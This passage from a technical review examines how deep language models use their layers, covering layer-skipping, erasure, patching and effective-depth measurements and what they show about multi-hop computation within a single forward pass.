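Skipping layer $s$ also changes all the layers between $s$ and $l$, so it combines direct and indirect effects. A local variant isolates the direct effects by subtracting only layer $s$'s contribution from the normal input of each later layer $l$, $\bar{h}_l := h_l-(a_s+m_s)$, and recomputing layer $l$ alone. Csordás and colleagues describe this procedure in words, though their printed formula subtracts the whole stream $h_s$. Zhang and colleagues also describe removing the source layer's contribution. In the chain network, removing layer 1's contribution of 3 from layer 3's normal input of 12 leaves 9, so layer 3 adds 9 instead of 12. This direct change is 25%, compared with 50% when the effect also passes through layer 2.

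The local variant shows links between pairs of layers, but these links may not form a chain. For example, layer 10 may affect layer 30 through information about grammar, while layer 30 may affect layer 50 through information about Lennon. Both links would show up even though no result passes from layer 10 through layer 30 to layer 50.

### Isolating what layers do together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, calculate how much of one layer's contribution depends on another's. If $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a state $h$, the effect of layer $i$ on a later layer $j$ is

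$$\delta_{ij}(h)=g_j(h+g_i(h))-g_j(h)$$

For layers 1 and 2 of the chain network, this gives $6-3=3$. For the additive network it gives $6-6=0$.

For a larger set of layers $T$, they run every subset $S$ of those layers and combine the results $F^S(h)$ with alternating signs:

$$U_T(h)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}F^S(h)$$

This removes everything due to smaller groups of layers. For all three layers together, the calculation gives $24-(12+12+12)+(6+6+6)-3=3$ in the chain network and $24-(12+18+21)+(6+9+15)-3=0$ in the additive network.

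Kim and Lim tested whether this joint part matters by deleting it from the stream in seven language models, using groups of two to six neighbouring layers. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, deleting it harmed next-token prediction more than deleting a random vector of the same size at the same place.

Three layers can have a joint effect without performing three dependent steps. Suppose layers 1 and 2 independently write two numbers and layer 3 multiplies them. The product requires all three layers, but the longest chain has only two steps. The number of partial runs also grows quickly, because a group of $k$ layers requires $2^k$ of them. Six layers need 64 runs, and twenty need more than a million. Like ordinary skipping, the method relies on states that the model would never normally reach. Kim and Lim applied it only to adjacent layers.

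### Finding when the model stops needing a token

If a calculation has several dependent steps, the tokens for its later steps might stay important until later layers. Csordás and colleagues test this with residual erasure. At one position $t$ and one layer $l$, they replace the stream with an average vector $\tilde{h}_l$, calculated over many tokens and examples:

$$\bar{h}_{l+1}[t]:=\tilde{h}_l$$

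One can change what is stored at one position at a given layer, leave all other positions at that layer unchanged, continue the run, and record the largest change in the probabilities of the answer tokens. Repeating this at each layer shows how late in the forward pass the answer still depends on what is stored at that position.

The test shows when information leaves a position, which may be well before the computation ends. In the invented 80-layer model described earlier, Lennon's name reaches the last position by layer 40. Erasing the state at "Imagine" after that would not affect the answer, although the model would still have to retrieve Yoko Ono.

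Integrated gradients offer a way to estimate importance without replacing a state outright. The method gradually changes the activations from a baseline $z'$ to their actual value $z$ and averages how strongly the output $F$ responds along the way. The share of the output that it assigns to activation $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(z_i-z'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(z'+\alpha(z-z'))}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

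The method distinguishes the two small networks when applied just after layer 1 with a baseline of zero. In the chain network, it assigns all 24 units of output to the running total, because the remaining layers multiply the total by four. In the additive network, it assigns 6 to the total and 18 to the copy of the input. But the result doesn't show how many steps remain, because a single layer that quadrupled the total would get the same attribution as two layers that each doubled it. The choice of baseline also affects the result.

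### Reducing many layers to one number

Researchers often condense such measurements into a single score so that they can compare questions or models. The depth score that Csordás and colleagues use is the average layer index, weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}$$

A layer's importance can be its average effect on later layers or its effect on the output. A higher score means that the important layers are later in the stack, not that there are more dependent steps. For example, $e_l$ can be the change in output from skipping layer $l$ in the small networks. In the chain network, each of the three changes is 12, so $d=2$. In the additive network, the changes are 3, 6 and 12, so $d\approx2.4$, which is higher even though this network has no chain.

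Csordás and colleagues had a related problem when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. After fine-tuning, the layers' effects on later layers and future predictions suggested much deeper computation. But on individual examples, the change was mostly in the last one or two tokens before the answer, and residual erasure showed no significant shift in when the model stopped depending on each token.

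Effective depth is another summary, usually the layer at which some measure crosses a threshold. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) defines it in three ways. The first two compare each layer's logit lens distribution with the final prediction. One is the layer where their KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, falls below half its maximum. The other is the layer where the overlap between their five most likely tokens first exceeds 0.3. The third is the layer where the average cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream changes from negative, meaning the contribution points against the stream, to positive, meaning it points in roughly the same direction.

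Hu and colleagues interpret this as a switch from removing features to strengthening them. For many models, the three definitions each give a different layer, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define effective depth without a threshold, from the similarity $c_{ij}$ between the states after layers $i$ and $j$. This similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and their formula is equivalent to

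$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}c_{ij}}$$

The value is $L$ if the states at different layers are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all alike. Gahtan and colleagues warn against treating a low value as evidence that a model wastes most of its layers. Each state contains everything earlier layers added, so neighbouring states are similar even when the layers do very different things. In an idealised model whose layers all write in unrelated directions, the formula gives $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 for any number of layers.

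A layer's index can't be converted into a number of steps either. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of different depths on the same artificial data. Once there were enough layers for the computation, deeper models spread it over all their layers. The same step can therefore finish at layer 4 in one model and layer 12 in another. Reporting circuit depth instead of layers, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) recommends, doesn't solve this, because circuit depth measures available depth.

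### Following an intermediate value

Causal patching tests whether the information at a particular place affects the answer. Curth and colleagues take a story and change one relation, such as "brother" to "uncle", so that the model's prediction changes from $o$ to $c$. They then run the changed story again but replace the state at one layer and position with the state from the original story. The recovery score measures how far this restores the original prediction:

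$$\mathrm{Rec}=\max\left\{0,\frac{D_{\mathrm{patch}}-D_{\mathrm{changed}}}{D_{\mathrm{original}}-D_{\mathrm{changed}}}\right\}$$

Here $D$ is the model's raw score for $o$ minus its score for $c$. If $D$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, the recovery score is 0.5. High recovery at the altered word means the answer still depends on information at that position, while high recovery at the last position means the relevant information has arrived there. Scores at positions in between can show which positions it passed through.

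Low recovery can mean that the information has already spread. In models fine-tuned on the family stories, Curth and colleagues found it much harder to restore "brother" in a story that said "uncle" than the reverse. These models passed more information about "uncle" to later positions, so replacing a single state no longer removed it.

High recovery also doesn't show which information the patch transfers. A patch at "Imagine" may transfer the song's name, its performer or both. Exchanging its state with that of another Lennon song, such as "Jealous Guy", could help isolate the performer. If later layers use only the performer, this exchange should leave the answer the same, while an exchange with a song by someone else should change it.

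Attribution graphs are meant to map a whole path of such values. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, builds a "replacement model" in which more interpretable components approximate the original MLPs. These components represent the model's activity as features, one of which might stand for Lennon. The package *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of each active feature on later features and on the output. The graph also includes input tokens and error nodes for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. A path from "Imagine" through a Lennon feature to "Yoko" would suggest a two-hop computation.

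The length of such a path depends partly on the tool used to trace it. According to the blog post *cross layer transcoders attribution graphs circuit tracing*, the mean path length for the same underlying model fell from 3.7 to 2.3 when researchers replaced components that write to one layer with components that can write to many. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and researchers can test it by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

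### What would demonstrate n dependent steps

A convincing demonstration would start with a task that can't be done in fewer than $n$ steps. The model should be able to recall each link but have no memorised shortcut from the first to the last, and there should be too many possible intermediate results for it to compute them all in parallel. It should answer in a single token, without chain of thought.

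Researchers would then have to identify all the intermediate values and change them one at a time. For example, the intermediate values for "the birthplace of the spouse of the performer of Imagine" should be John Lennon and then Yoko Ono, and the answer should be Tokyo. If researchers replace the representation of Lennon with that of Barack Obama, the next value should become Michelle Obama and the answer Chicago. Replacing the representation of Ono with that of Michelle Obama should also produce Chicago, without changing the earlier representation of Lennon. A random replacement of the same size should not produce Michelle Obama or Chicago.

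Replacing the representation of Lennon after the model has retrieved his spouse should have no effect. Replacing it earlier should also have no effect if researchers hold the representation of Ono fixed. Any remaining effect would show that information can reach the answer without passing through the representation of Ono.

If these tests succeed across many questions, they establish a used depth of at least $n$ hops for those questions. If they fail, the model might still have taken $n$ steps, with intermediate results in a form the researchers couldn't identify.

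## Do the later layers of deep models build on earlier results?

Csordás and colleagues studied this question mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They found that layers in the first half of the model strongly affect what later layers do, while layers in the second half mostly adjust the next-token prediction and barely affect one another. Harder questions didn't seem to make the model rely more on later layers, so they concluded that it doesn't combine intermediate results into longer computations. Their measurements support the claim about the second half fairly well, but don't rule out several steps that each depend on the one before.

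Most of the results come from ten problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. Csordás and colleagues chose math because earlier studies had found it more sensitive than most other tasks to removing or reordering layers. They repeated many of the tests on the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and on three models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 series. For the conference version, they added OLMo 2, another family of open models.

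### A change halfway through the stack

Csordás and colleagues measured each layer's contribution by dividing the length of the vector it adds by the length of the residual stream it receives. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, fell sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few. The drop was largest in the attention sublayers.

Some decline would occur in any network of this design. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in a direction unrelated to all the others, the stream is about $\sqrt{l}$ long after $l$ layers. The next layer's vector is then 32% as long as the stream after 10 layers and 16% as long after 40. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights. This effect is gradual, so it doesn't explain a sharp drop in the middle.

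The contributions also change direction at about the same point. After a stretch near the start where their cosine similarity with the stream was positive, most layers in the first half added vectors that pointed partly against the stream. From around the middle, layers added vectors that pointed partly along it. Csordás and colleagues interpret this change as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them. They also warn that cosine similarity won't reveal a new feature if the layer that writes it also strengthens old ones. A layer that retrieves "Yoko" while strengthening what is already in the stream could therefore look as if it only refined the prediction.

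Curth and colleagues tested pretrained models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on their family stories and found the same two trends in most of them. The main exception was Phi-1, a small Microsoft model in which the trend in direction seemed to be reversed. The pattern therefore extends beyond Llama and the ten maths problems.

A layer that adds little to the residual stream may still contribute an essential result. *Write Back the $\Delta$* (2026) attributes part of the decline in layers' relative contributions to normalisation, which keeps a layer's output from growing with the stream. It also distinguishes redundant output from redundant computation, since a layer can compute something informative even if much of what it writes is already in the stream.

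### Skipping layers in each half

Skipping layers provides stronger evidence. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors added by later layers changed considerably. When they skipped one in the second half, later layers added nearly the same vectors as before. The model's next-token prediction changed about as much in both cases. Layers in the second half thus make important corrections to the prediction, largely independently of one another.

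The two halves differed even more in their effects on future tokens. Skipping a second-half layer at earlier positions barely affected the computation at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens predictions also began to converge on the model's final output at about the layer where effects on future tokens faded. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half refines the current prediction and doesn't compute results that later tokens can reuse.

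The reported values are the largest effects over all tokens in the ten prompts. This makes the low values in the second half more convincing, because no token in the sample showed a strong dependence between those layers. The high values in the first half are less informative about typical behaviour, because one unusual token can produce them. Long unwritten chains of reasoning are also unlikely to appear on GSM8K, because its questions are mostly ordinary prose and its solutions spell out their intermediate results.

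Layers that don't depend on one another can still depend on an earlier result. In the invented 80-layer model described at the start, layers 41 to 65 retrieve Yoko Ono after Lennon's name has reached the last position. If each layer supplies part of the evidence for "Yoko", skipping one barely changes what the others add, but all of them still depend on Lennon's name. The skipping test would show mostly independent layers in the second half of the stack, even though the model performs its second hop there. The test on future tokens would also miss this hop, because the model uses the result immediately to predict "Yoko".

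Even if the second half added at most one step, the remaining 40 layers would have room for five hops if each hop took eight layers. The small GPT-2-style model that Yao and colleagues trained on invented people needed only a layer or two for some of its hops, though it had nothing else to learn. Csordás and colleagues say the first-half layers may build on one another's output. In local tests, they also found direct links between particular pairs of layers, some of them far apart, which they compare to induction heads.

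### Where the pattern varies

The division into halves was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. The largest of these, Qwen 3 32B, used all its layers, and its early layers mattered less than its late ones. Up to about layer 40, its layers seemed to collect information without building on what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens. A single layer then combined features from many of these layers and passed the result on to future tokens. As in Llama, the late layers had little effect on future predictions. Two models with similar training objectives can therefore use their layers quite differently, so it is risky to generalise from Llama 3.1 70B about how many steps a model takes.

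After instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, every layer of Llama 3.1 70B mattered somewhat more to future predictions, but the first half of the layers still mattered far more than the second half.

Weakly connected late layers also appear in models not trained on human language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the skipping method to 26 protein language models from seven families. These models learn to predict the amino acids in a protein sequence. Some predict from left to right, like Llama, and others fill in masked positions. For the masked models, the researchers measured the effects of skipping a layer on masked positions where they had not skipped it.

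In most model families, skipping an early layer changed later computation much more than skipping a late one. This pattern appeared even in the 35-million-parameter version of ESM2, a widely used protein model, and was stronger in larger versions. In the 15-billion-parameter version, many layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. The main exception was ESM3, which also takes protein structure and function as input. Its earliest layers had the weakest effects.

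Human language and multi-hop questions therefore can't fully explain why late layers depend so little on one another, and something common to these networks or their training must contribute. But the protein models may have had little need for long chains of steps, so the result doesn't show how many steps a model could take if a task required them.

### Tests with arithmetic, hops and difficulty levels

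Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that models perform later steps of a problem in later layers. They used residual erasure and integrated gradients on individual prompts, including an arithmetic problem and a two-hop question. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of the arithmetic problem stayed important until about the middle of the model and then stopped mattering, even the numbers needed for later steps. The result for the two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the model again showed little sign of useful computation. Llama 3.1 70B behaved similarly. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but tokens needed for later steps still did not stay important for longer than the others.

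This is evidence against a model working through a calculation from left to right and using each number only when it is needed, but it is compatible with other multi-step methods. For example, when four people add eight numbers in pairs, they use all eight in the first round but still need two more rounds, each of which depends on the previous round's results. An erasure test on this method would show all the numbers becoming unimportant at the same time.

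For a more systematic comparison, Csordás and colleagues calculated depth scores for MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, a dataset of factual questions with a known number of hops. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level or number of hops. If harder problems or longer chains relied more on later layers, the score should have risen. It stayed flat on both datasets, in the Llama models and in Qwen 3.

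This result is less informative than it seems because of how they measured the score. They chose positions within the answer, skipped layers up to that point and measured the effects only on later tokens. To answer "Yoko Ono", a model must finish both hops before it produces "Yoko". It needs neither hop to then predict "Ono", yet only tokens like "Ono" count towards the score. The score could therefore stay flat even if the model used many more layers to find the first token of a harder answer.

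In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to single-fact questions from MQuAKE and recorded the earliest layer at which each token of a correct answer reached the top ranks. The first token of an answer such as "New York City" did so at a much later layer than the second and third. This suggests that measurements from the rest of an answer underestimate the depth its first token needs. However, the four models they tested had at most eight billion parameters, and a token's late appearance doesn't show how many dependent steps came before it.

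Curth and colleagues criticise the same depth scores for averaging over all tokens in the answer and the difficulty levels for being too loosely defined. A MATH problem may be hard because it requires an unusual technique rather than a longer chain of steps. Twenty examples per level are also too few to rule out a small shift towards later layers. The flat scores are evidence against a large, general shift, but they can't show that a model takes the same number of steps for every question.

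### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

Csordás and colleagues then asked whether the extra layers of a deep model perform computations that a shallower model lacks. They compared two models from the Qwen 2.5 series, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, which share a vocabulary. For every layer $m$ of the small model and every layer $l$ of the large one, they trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ to predict the large model's stream from the small model's. They measured the relative error

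$$\frac{\lVert h^{14B}_l-f_{lm}(h^{1.5B}_m)\rVert_2}{\lVert h^{14B}_l\rVert_2}$$

Layers in the small model best matched layers at about the same relative depth in the large model. For example, a layer a quarter of the way through the small model best matched one about a quarter of the way through the large model. If the large model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should instead have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the larger model is probably a "stretched out" version of the smaller one, performing the same kind of computation in smaller steps.

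The diagonal is good evidence that the large model doesn't simply repeat the small model's computation and then add a long new stage at the end. It is weaker evidence about the number of dependent steps. A linear map can have a low error if it predicts most of what is in the stream, such as the current word, topic and grammar, but misses a small component that holds the result of an extra hop. That component might also appear only on rare questions, in which case missing it would barely affect the average error.

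Two models can also contain similar information at the same relative depth even if they computed it in different numbers of steps. The chain network and the additive network described earlier are an extreme case. Their streams are identical after every layer, so a linear map between them would have no error, although the chain network takes three dependent steps and the additive network takes one.

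Csordás and colleagues trained maps for all pairs of layers in only one pair of models, which took 80 GPU-days. They acknowledge that others should check the finding on different and deeper models.

The stretching account has to explain why deeper models nevertheless perform better. In a regression on 132 base models from a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that the number of layers predicted performance even after they controlled for the width of the stream and of the MLPs. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require longer chains, namely that extra layers reduce the error through ensemble averaging. To test this, they modelled the loss, a measure of prediction error, as

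$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_0+A\,w^{-a}+B\,\ell^{-b}+C\,D^{-c}$$

where $w$ is the width of the model, $\ell$ is its number of layers and $D$ is the amount of training data. The constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ and the exponents $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from fitting the formula to data, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error that no model can remove. Using about 200 results reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, Liu and colleagues estimated $b$ at 1.2 ± 0.3. The part of the loss due to limited depth therefore falls roughly in proportion to $1/\ell$, so doubling the number of layers cuts it roughly in half.

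Averaging would produce such a curve, but so can other processes. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate a much deeper one. When the deeper network's layers were unrelated to one another, the loss fell in proportion to $1/\ell$. When they shared the same weights and formed a smooth sequence of steps, the loss could also fall this way early in training, but fell more steeply with depth after longer training. The curve also describes average loss over ordinary text. A model could become able to chain one more fact with almost no effect on that average, because few words depend on that ability.

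### Refining a prediction can mean choosing the answer

When later layers refine a prediction, they can change the answer as well as the model's confidence in it. In multiple-choice tasks, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid answers, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking in the first half of each model, but their order was still unsettled. On MMLU, the leading option in Pythia-6.9B kept changing through the later layers.

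The researchers tested this division by copying activations between tasks. They ran the model on a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative and recorded the state at the position where it would answer. They then inserted that state at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they inserted it after the transition, the model answered "positive" or "negative", so by then the state at the last position already determined the kind of answer.

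The experiment supports the idea that the model first collects possible answers and then chooses between them, but it doesn't show how the later layers choose. They could compare the options in several steps that build on each other, or each layer could independently add some evidence for one option. The second possibility would fit the skipping experiments well. Either way, the later layers may determine whether the model answers correctly.

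Curth and colleagues also tested models on reasoning questions about family stories. In all of the models, the logit lens first gave a high probability to answer words such as "daughter" or "uncle" around two-thirds of the way through the layers. In the last layers, that probability fell again in almost every model, and the distribution became less concentrated. The researchers suggest that these layers may improve the model's calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match how often it is right.

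### The cost of removing a layer

Earlier pruning studies had shown that many deep layers can be removed with little loss in performance, but this conclusion depends on how the pruned model is tested. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU. In likelihood tests, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, scores fell mainly when they removed one of the earliest layers. In generation tests, where the model writes its own response, scores also fell substantially when they removed middle or deep layers.

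Which layers mattered also depended on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, looking up a value by its key depended almost entirely on the first few layers. Removing one of these reduced accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later layer had almost no effect. HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, showed a similar pattern with smaller losses. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, losses extended into the middle layers but stayed below ten points.

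The losses were much greater when the models had to write out solutions to GSM8K problems. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 could lower the score by 50 points or more. In layer 35, the model's last, removing a single attention head could lower the score by about 60 points, although most heads in that layer hardly mattered.

The Llama results fit the paper's general claim that reasoning relies on deep layers less well. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, removing early and middle layers hurt performance most. A version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model showed the same tendency. Song and colleagues conclude that the deepest layers of these two models mainly stabilise the result.

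Generation is a more demanding test partly because errors accumulate. If removing a layer gives each token a 1% chance of ruining a solution, a 100-token solution has only a 37% chance of avoiding such an error. The same damage might barely change the score on a likelihood test that compares a few short answers. A large drop in accuracy on a generation test can therefore come from small effects on many tokens, and doesn't show that the removed layer was part of a long chain of steps within any one forward pass. The written solution already carries intermediate results from one pass to the next.

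Song and colleagues' findings are thus compatible with the skipping experiments. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers in the second half of the model matter for the current prediction, and a model makes such a prediction for every token of a solution it writes.

In Qwen3-8B, a few layers were far more important than most, and the same was true of the heads in the last layer. This counts against treating all layers as interchangeable members of an ensemble, because if every layer made a similar correction, the others should largely compensate for the loss of one. Some of these layers and heads may perform a specific step that no other part of the model can replace. To find out whether that step uses an earlier result, researchers would have to change the result and follow the effect through the model.

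## Do models use more layers for harder problems?

If a model performs hops one after another, a question with more hops should use more of its layers, and the answer should appear later in the stack. In the invented 80-layer model described earlier, the model finishes retrieving Yoko Ono's name at layer 65. A question about her birthplace would need another retrieval, which could only start once her name was available. Every token passes through all 80 layers whatever the question, so using more layers here means that the answer depends on the computation in more of them.

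A model could also fit in another hop by starting earlier or using fewer layers per hop, so the answer might appear at the same layer for every question. If answers to harder questions don't appear in later layers, that is evidence against a fixed number of layers per hop, but it doesn't rule out serial hops.

### Effective depth by size, training and difficulty

Csordás and colleagues' depth scores for MATH and MQuAKE stayed flat, and Hu and colleagues got a similar result in a broader comparison of Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size they compared a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a version that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, which writes long chains of thought. For the two smaller sizes, the base models were Qwen's maths versions. The tasks were HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, which contains problems from a 2024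 mathematics contest for high-school students.

The table shows the effective depth of eight of the twelve models on GSM8K, with its ratio to the total number of layers in brackets. The first measure is the depth at which layers switch from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it. The other two compare logit lens predictions with the model's final prediction.

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Token overlap |
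|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| 1.5B R1-distilled | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 1 (0.07) | 23 (0.86) |
| 7B base | 28 | 11 (0.43) | 23 (0.86) | 24 (0.89) |
| 7B R1-distilled | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 24 (0.89) | 25 (0.93) |
| 14B base | 48 | 30 (0.65) | 40 (0.85) | 45 (0.96) |
| 14B R1-distilled | 48 | 30 (0.65) | 39 (0.83) | 44 (0.94) |
| 32B base | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 57 (0.91) | 59 (0.94) |
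| 32B R1-distilled | 64 | 42 (0.67) | 55 (0.88) | 58 (0.92) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth grows with the number of layers but stays at about the same fraction of the total. A deeper model would then also have more layers that only refine the prediction. The fraction is only roughly stable. It ranges from 0.43 to 0.73 when measured by cosine similarity, and it rises slightly with model size when measured by the logit lens. The four model sizes also cover only three depths, because the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers.

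Training on long chains of thought made little difference. The distilled 14B model was within one layer of its base model on all three measures, and the distilled 32B model reached its effective depth slightly earlier than its base model. Hu and colleagues attribute the distilled models' better reasoning to the longer text they write. This is plausible, because a model that writes down each intermediate result doesn't need to do more within any one forward pass.

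Distillation teaches a model to imitate another model's text, so the comparison doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed layers from base, instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learning versions of models. The same layers were critical for mathematics in all versions, and removing them reduced accuracy by up to 80%. Factual recall had no such critical layers. This suggests that pre-training determines which layers matter most for mathematics, although further training could still lead those layers to perform more steps that depend on earlier ones. Song and colleagues conclude that distillation can change how much reasoning relies on deep layers, so the two studies disagree at least about distillation.

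Difficulty had little effect on effective depth. On HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, in order of increasing difficulty, the effective depth of the 14B base model was 27, 30 and 30 by cosine similarity, 40, 40 and 42 by KL divergence, and 45 on all three by token overlap. In the 32B base model, the KL measure was highest on HellaSwag, the easiest task.

The choice of measure changed effective depth far more than the choice of task did. For the 14B base model on GSM8K, the three definitions put it at layer 30, 40 or 45, a spread five times as large as the biggest shift between tasks. By the first definition, the model uses about a third of its layers for refinement, and by the last only 4%. The cut-offs for the logit lens measures are also conventions, and changing them would change the effective depth. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are unstable. For example, the distilled 1.5B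 model's effective depth by KL divergence was 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24, probably because the divergence on GSM8K dipped below the cut-off in an early layer.

### Hard problems are mostly made of easy tokens

An AIME problem, like one from MATH, can be hard without having many hops. A written solution also divides the work into small steps, and the model can read each one before starting the next. So predicting one token of that solution may take no more dependent steps than predicting the end of a HellaSwag passage.

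Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed differences partly because they averaged over many tokens. If ten tokens in a 200-token solution each needed ten more layers than the tokens of an easier solution, the average would rise by only half a layer, which would be hard to see in the table above.

Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked the model's eventual prediction highest during ordinary text prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, that layer was about 5 for determiners such as "the" and near 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Any average over a passage therefore depends heavily on the passage's mix of words.

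In mathematical solutions, the tokens whose predictions settle in late layers are often part of the calculation. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, call a token "deep-thinking" if its logit lens distribution comes close to the final one only in about the last 15% of layers. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 36 layers, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens after a plus or equals sign and the answer, "13", settled late. Later copies of "13" settled in earlier layers than the first, as one would expect if the model could now read the number from the text.

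Chen and colleagues found that solutions with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens, whose predictions settle only in late layers, were usually more accurate. The average correlation was 0.69 across eight model variants and four benchmarks, but they calculated each correlation from only five groups of solutions, and a few were negative. These correlations don't measure problem difficulty, so they don't show that solutions to harder problems contain more deep-thinking tokens. A prediction can also settle late because several continuations are nearly equally likely, even if the model didn't compute a long chain of steps.

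### Family stories with two to ten hops

Curth and colleagues avoided both problems by varying the number of hops in their family stories and measuring only the single token that answers the question. They tested 29 pretrained models with 12 to 48 layers on 100 stories of each length. In the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the logit lens began to give correct answers several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all lengths. The smaller models also answered poorly, so they may have done little multi-step reasoning.

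In causal patching tests, information about a changed relation began to spread to later positions at an earlier layer in longer stories than in shorter ones. In stories about only brothers and sisters, it also reached the final position earlier when the story was longer, but this effect disappeared when the stories included other relations. The tests used at most 30 stories for each model and length.

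Models thus seem to use more layers for longer chains partly by starting sooner. Effective depth doesn't capture this earlier start, because it marks only where refinement takes over. When Curth and colleagues applied the cosine measure to their own stories, they found only small, inconsistent differences between hop counts in pretrained models. The choice of measure therefore explains part of their disagreement with Hu and colleagues, even on a task with a known number of hops.

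Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited. They plot the shifts as curves but don't estimate how many more layers a model uses for each additional hop.

Questions about remembered facts fit the prediction less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on two- to four-hop MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. At the last position of the question, Llama's final answer first became readable at layer 10.1 on average for two hops, 4.6 for three and 4.2 for four. On the four-hop questions, the answer became readable at an earlier layer, on average, than the first bridge entity, which became readable at layer 5.6 at the end of the subject's name. In GPT-J, the averages for the final answer were 8.4, 5.1 and 9.5, with no steady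 trend.

Liu and colleagues argue that early layers recall many associated entities at once and that later attention layers select among them. If so, an early trace of the answer could be more like a guess than the result of a calculation. Text that Patchscopes generates from early layers is also noisy and can name the right entity by chance. After the researchers filtered out doubtful readings, entities further along the chain did tend to appear in later layers at the subject's name. The figures are evidence against a strict schedule in which nothing about the second hop is present before the first is complete, but they don't show that the model's answer was fixed by layer 4.

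### Fine-tuning makes the pattern clearer

Pretraining may rarely have required models to follow long chains of family relationships, so Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They replaced the names with labels such as "Person1" so that the models couldn't memorise families. The team used both full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here only in the attention sublayers.

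Full fine-tuning and LoRA both produced models that solved new stories of the lengths they had trained on. In the fully fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones, correct answers appeared in later layers when the story was longer. In the LoRA models, they appeared at similar layers for all lengths. But patching showed that both kinds of model used more layers to combine information from longer stories, starting earlier and finishing later. Fine-tuning also made the cosine results consistent. In almost all of the fine-tuned models, the layers' contributions were markedly less aligned with the residual stream for stories with more hops, which Curth and colleagues interpret as a sign of more new computation.

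After full fine-tuning, the models could no longer predict ordinary text. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15.6 to over 1,000, but only to 15.7 after LoRA. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Because the fully fine-tuned models no longer handled ordinary language, they could use all their layers for family relations. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general model can't do this because it needs some layers, particularly the early ones, for basic text processing.

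The fully fine-tuned models also got worse on stories with 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models stayed accurate. The fully fine-tuned models may have learned to use all their layers on the training lengths, leaving none for longer chains, or they may equally have overfitted to those lengths. The longer stories also contain a higher proportion of sibling relations, which often leave the answer unchanged, so 15 hops may take little more work than 10.

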